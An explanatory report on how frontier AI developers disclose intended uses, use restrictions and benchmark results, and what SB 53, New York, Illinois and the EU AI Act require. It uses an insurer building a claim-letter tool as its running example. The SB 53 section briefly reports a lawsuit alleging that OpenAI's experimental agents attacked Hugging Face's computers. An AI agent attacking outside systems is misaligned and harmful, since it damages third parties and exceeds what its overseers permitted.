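# Intended uses, use restrictions and benchmark results in frontier AI model disclosures

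## What are intended uses, use restrictions and benchmark results?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company that releases one usually publishes a document alongside it. In that document or in pages linked from it, the company states the model's intended uses (what it is for), use restrictions (what nobody may use it for) and benchmark results (how it scored on tests). These statements matter most to a downstream deployer, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or operations.

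Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) covers intended uses, use restrictions and benchmark results in eight pages. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 as its most advanced model. It has since moved on to the Gemini 4 series, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a lower-cost model in that series on 18 November 2026. Under "Benefit and Intended Usage", the card recommends Gemini 3 Pro for applications that need agentic performance (carrying out many-step tasks with tools), advanced coding, understanding of long or multimodal material, or algorithmic development. Under "Acceptable Usage", it refers developers to Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and lists four classes of system that should not contain the model, including systems that engage in illicit activities or misinformation. The card also has a table of test scores. Google DeepMind's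 website lists 20 tests, with results for Gemini 3 Pro, its predecessor and two competitors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.0% on the problems of a 2025 American mathematics contest and 91.9% on a set of hard science questions.

An intended use is a task, user or setting for which the developer states that the model is suitable. *Building a model card*, by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, advises model card authors to cover languages, fields and domains when describing intended uses, and to add the areas where the model will probably do badly. Those areas are out-of-scope uses, meaning that the developer considers the model unsuitable for them, whether or not anyone forbids them. A use restriction limits who may use the model or what they may use it for, and a developer can impose it through a policy, contract, licence or technical barrier. A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks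 with a scoring rule.

### Ability, suitability, permission and testing

A model's capabilities, the uses it suits, the uses its developer permits and what the developer tested often differ. They are easy to confuse, and confusing them can cause serious mistakes.

The difference between what a model can do and what its users are allowed to do with it is most visible in Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards (technical measures, such as refusals and filters, that enforce a restriction) in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. If Fable refuses to answer a laboratory's virology question, the refusal therefore reflects Anthropic's rules and is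 almost no evidence of how much virology the model knows.

Developers just as commonly permit uses for which a model is unsuitable. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 under a modified MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything with it. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in the model card, quoted in Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, that it did not support uses "that require the generated text to be true", because models of this kind do not distinguish fact from fiction. A newspaper could have used GPT-2 to write its news pages without breaking OpenAI's rules, but it would have printed many false statements.

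Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* rightly keeps licence terms out of the section on uses and has authors link to the licence instead. But its field for out-of-scope use combines uses for which the model will not work with things users ought not to do with it. A reader who finds "medical diagnosis" there cannot tell whether the model is bad at diagnosis or the developer forbids it.

Whether a use has been tested is a separate question. In its *Model card* for a July 2020 model that summarises text, OpenAI gave the primary use as summarising material from two named collections, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles, "as this is where we have evaluated its performance". A company that ran the model on insurance letters might have got good summaries, but it could see from the card that it was going beyond what OpenAI had evaluated.

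### How a benchmark works

A benchmark item can be as simple as a labelled photograph. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) documents a program that decides whether a face in a picture is smiling. Someone has already labelled each test picture "smiling" or "not smiling". The program gives its own answer without seeing the label, and the answer counts as correct if it matches the label and as an error otherwise. The score comes from counting these results over the whole set.

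Even here, one run yields several scores. Suppose the set holds 200 pictures, 150 of them labelled "smiling". The program marks 135 of those as smiling, along with 10 of the 50 unsmiling faces. It is right 175 times out of 200, an accuracy of 87.5%. Its false negative rate, the share of smiling faces it missed, is 15 in 150, or 10%. Its false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces it marked as smiling, is 10 in 50, or 20%. Two other rates are shares of the program's answers. Of the 145 faces it marked as smiling, 10 were not, a false discovery rate of about 7%. Of the 55 it marked as unsmiling, 15 were smiling, a false omission rate of about 27%.

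Which figure matters depends on the use. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may care most about a low false negative rate, so that they miss no one, while the people being watched would prefer a low false positive rate. They recommend listing all the values and explaining which ones the developer prioritized.

The mathematics contest in Google's table is scored the same way, except that the correct answer is a whole number instead of a label. Other tests in the table need more complex scoring rules. In one, the model runs a simulated vending business, and the score is the business's average net worth at the end ($5,478.16 for Gemini 3 Pro). A competitive programming test gives the model a rating like a chess player's. A test of reading scanned documents counts the corrections the output would need, so a lower score is better.

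### Where model cards came from

Mitchell and eight co-authors circulated their proposal in 2018 and presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They objected that companies released trained models with hardly any information about how well they worked or for what purposes, so users discovered the faults afterward. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and her co-authors pointed out that makers of electronic components have long supplied datasheets giving a part's performance under different test conditions, but that machine learning had no equivalent.

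"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a "model card" of one to two pages, in nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The intended use section has fields for primary uses (as broad or narrow as the developer had in mind), primary users (such as hobbyists or businesses) and out-of-scope uses. The last field is modelled on the warning labels on food and toys, and its sample entries are concrete, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

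Their most demanding request was for scores broken down by relevant group of people, by the equipment that captured the input (such as a camera's lens) and by the surroundings (such as poor light). A single average can hide a group for whom the model fails. They also wanted scores for combinations, because a model can do acceptably on women as a whole and on older people as a whole but badly on older women.

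The card for the smile detector lists light intended uses, such as putting cartoon smiles on pictures or finding the smiling photographs in an album, as well as describing images to blind people. It calls the program unsuitable for detecting emotion, because the people who labelled the pictures judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. The program was tested on a public collection of celebrity photographs. All four error rates were between 4% and 14% over the whole set, but when the results were split by age and gender, the false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group. When the program reported a smile on an older man, it was often wrong. Based on these results, the card advises that the detector might not suit a diverse audience and would work best where finding a smile matters more than noticing its absence, as in an app that collects fun moments.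 It also lists what could not be checked, including differences by skin type, for which the collection had no labels.

The card's task, test and advice are consistent because the program does only one thing, and it is tested on that thing. The card contains no prohibitions. Its out-of-scope entry describes what the labels mean, and a reader can work out why it is there.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for software developers choosing a component, organisations deciding whether to adopt a product, policymakers, and people whom a model affects without their consent. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading results, so they wanted outside audits as well.

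### One model, thousands of purposes

OpenAI adopted the format early, publishing a card with the full version of GPT-2 (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). The card kept the same three fields and, much like the smile detector's, contained a short list and a warning. It listed researchers as the primary users, and writing assistance, creative writing and entertainment as likely secondary uses. OpenAI also advised against building GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployer first studied its biases for the intended use.

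In 2020 OpenAI opened an API through which other companies' software could send text to its GPT-3 models and get text back. OpenAI said that most AI systems serve a single use, whereas customers could try the API on virtually any task in English. It said it found the downstream uses hard to predict, and gave this as a reason for keeping the models on its own servers, where it could still adjust access. Instead of listing uses, OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, asking how open-ended and how risky it was, who the end users were, and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It cut off applications that it found to cause harm, such as harassment or spam.

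This shifted the emphasis from intended uses to use restrictions. The smile detector's developers knew what it would be used for and described that use. Customers decide how to use a general-purpose model, so its developer can most easily specify in advance what it will prohibit. Descriptions of intended use therefore became vaguer. A photo-album company could find its own product on the smile detector's card, whereas Google's card lists "algorithmic development", an ability that thousands of products might use, without identifying a particular user.

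The tests changed as well. Gemini 3 Pro has no single purpose, so each of the 20 tests in Google's table samples an ability that various products might need, such as reading charts or repairing software. The selection of tests also changes between models. The table that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 4 Neon a year later includes two composite indices and a coding test that the earlier one lacked.

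Results by group have mostly disappeared from these disclosures. Hugging Face still recommends them in its template, but acknowledges that authors most commonly use the section to report overall benchmark scores. Google's table compares Gemini 3 Pro with rival models and has no row for any group of users. It does break down one result by input length, which makes that row more informative than most of the others. On a test of finding particular items in a long text, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at one million, the longest input it accepts. An average of the two figures would have hidden this drop from a law firm planning to load an entire case file.

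### The documents and their readers

As models took on more purposes, the model card also acquired neighbours.

| Document | Who writes it | Length | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Usually the model's developer, sometimes the site that hosts the model | One to two pages as Mitchell and colleagues proposed it; eight for Gemini 3 Pro | People deciding whether and how to use the model |
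| System card | The developer, with contributions from outside testers | Often hundreds of pages | Safety researchers, regulators, specialist journalists |
| Transparency report | The developer, because California's law SB 53 requires it when a frontier model comes out | No standard length; a model card or system card can serve as one | Regulators and the public |
| Usage policy | The developer, for all or most of its models at once | Typically one web page | Customers and users, whom it binds |

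People other than a model's developer can write its model card. Hugging Face staff, for example, wrote the GPT-2 card on the company's site, quoting OpenAI where they could. System cards come from the developer and focus on safety testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has 212 pages. The card for the earlier Claude Fable 5 had 319, and even a reviewer who routinely reads these cards skipped parts of it when writing *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The names of these documents also vary. For Gemini 4 Argon, a larger model in the same family as Neon, Google published a separate *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers safeguards, access for trusted users and severe risks.

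A long disclosure may not tell a deployer which uses are intended or prohibited. Anthropic's September card has 40 pages of capability tests, from software engineering to organic chemistry. Its only sentence on prohibited uses refers the reader to the Usage Policy, and its table of contents has no heading for intended uses.

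## Why do companies that build on a model need this information?

A company that builds on a model has to choose the model, check that the developer allows the planned use, test the model, write contracts and instructions, and keep up with changes after launch. Each of these tasks requires some facts that only the developer can provide.

An insurer that settles home and travel claims in Finnish and Swedish might want a model to read the claim form, the policy wording and any reports, and then draft a letter telling the claimant whether the insurer will pay all, part or none of the claim, and why. A claims handler would check each draft before it goes out. The insurer could answer some of its questions about the model, but not all, from the documents that leading developers publish.

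| Decision | What the documents usually answer | What they leave to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | How the model scores against rivals on general tests; how much text it accepts | Whether it understands Finnish insurance terms |
| Ruling out forbidden uses | Whether the developer allows claim decisions, and on what conditions | Which of those conditions apply to its own workflow |
| Planning tests | Which abilities the developer measured | How often the letters are wrong in each language |
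| Contracts and instructions | Who is responsible for the output | What handlers should look for in a draft |
| Rechecking after an update | New scores; new policy text and its start date | Whether last month's correct letters would still come out correct |

### Shortlisting

The insurer cannot try every model on the market, so it needs a few comparable facts to narrow dozens of candidates to three or four. Without them, it may spend weeks testing a model that handles Finnish badly, or overlook one that handles it well.

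Benchmark scores help with this first cut. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024: eight in product roles, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. A poor score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it deployed, and people in product and policy roles nearly always wanted further evidence before making a real decision. One software developer had seen colleagues make minor code changes because of a benchmark, but had never seen anyone launch a product or hold one back because of one.

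van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found much the same among 19 practitioners, most of whom build products on other companies' models. In interviews between February and May 2025, seven of them mentioned consulting benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model, one of them to "narrow down my search". None ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product. One engineer who consulted leaderboards for selection also called the big suites "bordering on useless" for his own context. The two views are compatible, since a score that is good enough to drop a model from a list may still say very little about claim letters.

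Our insurer would find a separate score for each of its languages most useful, because a model that is excellent in Swedish but clumsy in Finnish could still have a good average score.

The insurer also needs to know where a score came from. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with twelve people (the abstract says ten) about what they use test results to decide and what information they find missing. Nearly all the technical evaluators wanted to know whether they could rerun a test, and every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the result. An insurer could also ask who reported a result, but it will seldom find results from a second party to compare, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs in the public data the team collected. The interviews are weaker evidence about ordinary deployers, since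 most of the twelve test models for a living or work on policy, and none is listed as choosing models for a business such as an insurer.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Users may have preferred documented models, or the makers of popular models may have taken more trouble over their cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that by January 2026 there were cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models whose weights anyone can download and run.

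Having a card no longer separates good candidates from bad ones, so the insurer has to look at its contents. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that a keyword search of 18 popular cards on Hugging Face found something on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. A deployer could learn from the other six how to run the model, but probably not whether it suited the job.

### Ruling out forbidden uses

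The insurer needs to know whether the developer allows its model to be used in claim decisions before it builds anything. If it learns of a restriction late, it may have to redesign the product or hire reviewers it did not budget for. It could also lose the model, because Anthropic reserves the right to limit or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats "determining the outcome of a claim" as high-risk. A qualified person has to review the model's recommendation, with authority to change it, before the insurer acts on it, and the insurer has to tell the claimant that it used AI. But the policy has several exceptions, so the answer depends on how the insurer arranges the work:

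- If a handler decides the claim and the model only writes the letter, the requirements do not apply, because the model is carrying out a decision that a person has already made.
- If the model proposes a refusal, both requirements apply.
- If the model approves a claim in full, the insurer may pay without human review where the law permits. Paying 80% of the claim does need review, because Anthropic does not count a reduced amount as "wholly favorable".

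There is also an exception for internal drafting, but it does not cover this insurer's draft, because the draft is itself the recommendation the insurer finally delivers.

Other developers draw the line elsewhere. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. The list of areas includes insurance, the actions include transactions, and there is no exception for decisions in the customer's favour. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* also names insurance, but prohibits only unsupervised automated decisions that have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights". If the insurer wanted to pay small claims automatically, then, Anthropic would allow it and Google apparently would too, while OpenAI seems to require a human reviewer. (The insurer also has legal duties of its own,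 whichever supplier it chooses.)

Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field. A handler who reads only Swedish can hardly review a refusal written in Finnish in any meaningful way, so the insurer needs qualified reviewers for both languages.

The insurer could also break a rule unrelated to insurance. It might plan to keep a year's worth of letters and use them to train a small, cheap model of its own. OpenAI forbids customers to train substitutes for its models on the models' output unless their agreement expressly permits it, and Anthropic requires prior authorisation for training on output. An insurer that discovers this after a year will have based its plan to save money on letters it cannot use for training.

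An insurer that reads only the model card may miss all of this. Chae and colleagues found a reference to an acceptable use policy for 106 of their 500 models (21.2%). Another 19.2% were Alibaba's Qwen models, whose cards and licences don't refer to the usage policy Alibaba has published for them.

### Planning its own tests

No developer is likely to have tested its model on Finnish travel claims, so the insurer has to do that itself. It needs a clear account from the developer of what has already been tested, so that it can spend its effort on the rest.

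That effort can be considerable. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied working AI agents between April and November 2025, through interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. One of the 20 teams had built a system that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. There was no public data to test it on, so the team spent months collecting cases and having experts label them. Once the system was running, its mistakes appeared only later, as financial losses or delays for patients. The team therefore had another model rate its confidence in each answer, and had experts review the doubtful answers and people check a random sample of the confident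 ones.

Our insurer would face the same delay. If the model wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, the error may never be recorded.

Suppose the insurer runs 200 old Finnish claims through the model and finds no serious mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1.5%, because a model that errs that often has roughly a 5% chance of getting through 200 claims without a mistake. With 20,000 Finnish claims a year, that would be 300 wrong letters. To rule out an error rate above 0.3% with the same confidence, a handler would have to check about 1,000 claims and find no serious mistakes. If the developer had published separate results for Finnish and Swedish instead of a single average, the insurer could spend most of its checking time on the weaker language, rather than splitting the time evenly or guessing which language needs more.

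The insurer also needs to know what data the model was trained on. Published rulings on insurance complaints are convenient test cases because they include a correct answer and the reasons for it, but the model may do much better on them than on new claims if they were in its training data. The insurer's own confidential files are safer test cases if they have never been online.

### Contracts and instructions

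Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the customer is "solely responsible" for its use of the output and for checking that the output is accurate and appropriate for its use case, with human review where that makes sense. A high score on a model card is not a warranty, so an insurer that priced the project expecting OpenAI to share the cost of wrong letters would be mistaken.

Under the same terms, OpenAI will not use customers' content to develop or improve its services. Claim files contain medical and financial details, so the insurer needs a promise like this in writing before it sends any. Pan and colleagues report that the team with the insurance-approval system also relied on a contract, which stops the model provider from training on the team's medical records.

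If the insurer buys the drafting tool from a software company instead of building it, the contract between them has to include the model developer's conditions. Somebody has to provide the qualified reviewer, tell the claimant about the AI, and give notice when the underlying model changes. If the contract doesn't assign these tasks, the software company and the insurer may each assume that the other is doing them.

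The insurer's instructions to claims handlers also depend on the developer's account of the model's weaknesses. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro's score drops steeply on very long inputs, so the insurer can tell handlers not to load a whole claim history at once and expect the model to find every relevant detail. Developers rarely describe weaknesses this precisely, at least for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of those models' cards frequently relied on broad disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing any observed failures. An instruction to check every date and exclusion clause in Finnish drafts would be far more useful to a handler than such a disclaimer, but without the developer's help the insurer has to discover for itself that these are the model's weak spots.

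### Deciding what to recheck after an update

Both the model and the rules can change while the insurer's product stays the same.

The insurer first needs to know whether the model name in its software refers to a fixed version, which it often does not. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that language models give, covered 41 models from eight developers. Only five of the models offered a dated snapshot, a version frozen on a given day. The researchers had to access the others by a general name or version number, and the developer can update some of those without notice. As a precaution, the researchers recorded the model name returned with every answer, along with a system fingerprint (a code that identifies the setup behind the answer) where the developer supplied one. An insurer that kept the same log might notice that something had changed, but it would still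 have to ask the developer what it was.

A newer model can perform worse in a particular product even if it is better in general. Pan and colleagues heard from teams whose prompts and tests were so closely fitted to one model's behavior that switching to a new model could break the workflow. One team kept the old model running alongside the new one for that reason. The insurer therefore also needs to know how long the old version will remain available. It could use a description of the change to decide how much to retest. If the developer had only adjusted its cybersecurity filters, a small sample of claims might be enough, but a newly trained model would need to be tested on the full set in both languages.

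The rules have changed just as quickly. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* said the high-risk requirements applied only where a model's output was consumer-facing, not to dealings between businesses. A software firm that sold claim recommendations to insurers could have concluded it was exempt. The current policy applies those requirements to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the policy, dates the new version to 12 November 2026.

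OpenAI's new rules took effect eight days later. Its *Usage policies* (2025) had required human review for automated "high-stakes decisions". The new version refers to "high-stakes actions" and explicitly includes transactions and submissions, which makes it harder to argue that an automatic payment falls outside the rule. An insurer that had checked its design against both policies in September would have had to check it again before the end of November.

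Both companies announce such changes. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates its policy, and OpenAI posted its revision 30 days before it took effect. OpenAI's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021, so someone at the insurer should be responsible for reading them.

### Can a company just run its own tests?

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that serious companies test models on their own work and pay little attention to what developers publish. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose a model by trying the most powerful ones they could get on their own task. Seventeen of the 20 teams ended up with closed models, which they could examine only from the outside. Fifteen had no benchmark set, not even a private one, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests. A software developer in Hardy and colleagues' study said that to find out which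 model works best for a task, "you basically just need to test it for that task".

On the quality of claim letters, the sceptic is right. No published score can replace reading a few hundred drafts in each language.

But the insurer can't learn everything it needs to know from the model's drafts. It can't tell from an excellent refusal that the developer requires a person to review it, or from a test in December that the developer will replace the model in February.

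*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the adopting company as a principal and the model as its agent, much like an employer and a job applicant. The company cannot determine what data the model learned from or how it was trained. Benchmarks and model cards partly make up for this, but only if developers disclose the relevant facts, which they often don't. Chae and colleagues found that makers of open-weight models rarely disclose in any standard way which other models' output they trained on, so a deployer cannot use the published documents to judge the risk that test material entered the training data by that route.

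Many companies do not test their products thoroughly. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements, often because they could not tell whether the prompt, the search component or the model was at fault. The same paper cites an earlier study at Microsoft, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of teams had proper ways to evaluate their products.

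These interviews don't settle whether the problem is worst in small firms, which have the fewest people to spare. Two of the 19 practitioners worked in organisations with fewer than five people. One called the team's judgments "entirely subjective and entirely qualitative", while the other ran the same prompts for one character after another and marked each result in an enormous spreadsheet. The practitioner who reported that some teams launch without any evaluation worked for an organisation with more than 500 people. The teams Pan and colleagues studied are probably more careful than most, since they had working products and the researchers found many of them through their own contacts.

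A small insurer that can spare two handlers for a week will check perhaps a few hundred letters. For most other things it will rely on what the developer says, and it has no test of its own that would catch the developer's errors or omissions.

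## What does the law require developers to disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union (EU) have passed laws requiring developers of powerful models to state what the models are for and what restrictions apply to their use. None of these laws requires developers to publish scores on general benchmarks, so the tables of test results in release documents are voluntary.

### California's SB 53

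In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models, and convened a working group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the group's principles without endorsing any bill. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 turned those principles into law and has been in force since the start of 2026. In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch". By then, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators had dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

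*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

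A company is a frontier developer only if it uses that much computing power itself, so our insurer would not become one by fine-tuning a model on its old letters. The same is true of a software company that adapts a frontier model for insurers, so SB 53 does not require that company to publish anything about the adapted version.

Whenever a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it has to publish a transparency report on its website no later than the release. The report must contain:

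1. the developer's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the kinds of output it supports, such as text or images;
6. the model's intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

The law doesn't define "intended uses" or set a minimum level of detail. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could probably comply by writing that its model is for "a wide range of professional and personal tasks", and the insurer would learn nothing from that. The languages item has the same weakness, because a developer can list Finnish as supported whether the model writes it well or badly.

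SB 53 also does not specifically require developers to disclose out-of-scope uses. OpenAI warned that GPT-2 was unsuited to uses that require the text to be true. That warning would be optional under SB 53 because it described a weakness and did not restrict use. The law covers only "generally applicable" restrictions, so it seems to exclude terms that a developer agrees with a single customer.

A developer that uses a system card as its report must still publish the seven items "clearly and conspicuously", but it doesn't have to give intended uses their own heading.

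Whether an update requires a new report depends largely on whether the model counts as "substantially modified", which the law also leaves open. Large developers must explain in a published policy how they decide. If a developer concludes that its new safeguards are not a substantial change, the insurer gets no new report, even if those safeguards stop the model from discussing some of the injuries in the insurer's travel claims.

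#### What large developers add

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Its transparency report must summarise its risk assessments under the framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to comply with the framework.

These additions all concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A thousand wrongly refused travel claims would not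 meet this definition.

#### No duty to publish benchmark scores

None of the seven items or the additional requirements for large developers calls for a benchmark score, unless the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment. A report might therefore have to summarise how well a model attacks computer networks, but it would not have to say how well the model reads an insurance policy. The legislature wrote in its findings that information about frontier AI capabilities would benefit public trust, but in the binding part of the law it only encouraged developers to match or exceed the industry's best practices.

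SB 53 therefore allows a developer to choose its own tests, change them from one model to the next, leave out any its model did badly on, or publish no scores at all.

SB 53 probably doesn't prohibit publishing a misleading benchmark score. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and, for large developers, compliance with their own frameworks, so an exaggerated claim about a model's ability in Finnish would fall outside it. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general might still argue that a report with a false list of intended uses is not a "compliant document", but the law doesn't settle the point.

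#### Penalties and redactions

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for large frontier developers only. Smaller frontier developers must publish the same seven items but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an insurer that relied on a poor report when choosing a model cannot sue for it.

Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer would struggle to justify redacting intended uses on any of these grounds, and the provision matters much more for risk assessments.

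SB 53 does not replace other law. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its experimental agents attacked Hugging Face's computers. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition law and a nuisance provision, not SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards. The case is about containing dangerous models, so it is only an indirect guide, but it suggests that California might use its general business law against false statements that SB 53 does not cover.

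### New York and Illinois

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template. Their requirements for intended uses and restrictions are almost identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed both list the same seven items as California's law, in the same order. A developer that satisfies California on these points can publish the same page for all three states.

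| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |
| Intended uses and general restrictions | Required | Required | Required |
| General benchmark scores | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York, in the Senate's version |
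| Main addition | None | A state office that can make rules | A yearly independent audit |

New York's additions could matter more in time. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risk, while California only requires them to describe it. The law also gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial regulator, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If that authority is broad enough, the office could define what a statement of intended uses must contain without new legislation. Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years, but it covers their owners, addresses and contacts, not what their models do.

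The Illinois Senate's version requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about a model more easily. This requirement doesn't cover the seven basic items, so an insurer that wanted to use software to compare the intended uses and languages of 30 models would still have to collect them by hand. The audit covers the whole transparency section, so the auditor would check that a large developer had published its model's intended uses, but would have no duty to check that the model performed well in them.

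All three laws could lose force if Congress or the courts intervene. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to share more information with companies that build on their models than California's SB 53 does, though mostly in private. Article 53 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and applies much more widely than SB 53. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of California's.

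Article 53 requires providers to prepare documentation for two audiences. Annex XI lists what providers must document for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who can request the file. Annex XII lists the minimum that providers must give to downstream providers, the companies that integrate the model into their own AI systems.

| Information | In the file for authorities | In the documents for downstream providers |
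|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model is intended to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| Formats of input and output | Yes | Yes, including their maximum size |
| Type and origin of the training and testing data | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes, in detail for the most powerful models | No |

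Evaluation results are the most important omission for our insurer. Authorities can see them, but the insurer has no automatic right to them, even though it has to decide whether to send the model's letters to claimants.

The insurer's rights also depend on how it gets its drafting tool. If it builds the tool itself, it is a downstream provider and should receive the Annex XII documents. If it buys a finished tool from a software company, it is only a "deployer" under EU law. The software company then receives the documents, and the insurer would be wise to require copies in its contract.

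#### The Model Documentation Form

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply, and it includes a Model Documentation Form. Marks beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Three fields concern use, and all of them are meant for downstream providers as well as authorities:

- **Acceptable use policy.** The provider links to its policy, attaches a copy, or states that it has none.
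- **Intended uses.** The provider describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits.
- **Types of AI system.** The provider describes either the systems the model can go into or the systems it should not go into.

The choice in the second field is unfortunate because it lets a provider fill in "intended uses" with only a list of prohibitions. An insurer that received such a form would know that it must not build a surveillance system, but not whether the provider considered the model suitable for insurance letters.

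The form has no field for benchmark results. The Code covers evaluation of the most powerful models in its separate Safety and Security chapter (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025).

Downstream providers can request more information from a developer that has signed the Code. The developer must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, if the provider needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system or to comply with the AI Act. The developer can withhold trade secrets. Our insurer could ask which Finnish and Swedish tests the developer ran and what the scores were, but if the developer had run none, the chapter would not require it to run any.

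This right could help the insurer even before it chooses a model, because it belongs to companies that "intend to integrate" one. Signatories have to publish contact details for such requests and keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. An insurer in a dispute over a two-year-old letter could therefore ask for the documentation from that time, although under the chapter signatories commit to giving downstream providers only the latest version.

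The Code only encourages signatories to consider making the information public, so a journalist, a claimant or a company outside the EU may never see it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk as defined in the Act.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta declined. Companies must comply with Article 53 whether or not they sign, and signing does not conclusively prove that they comply.

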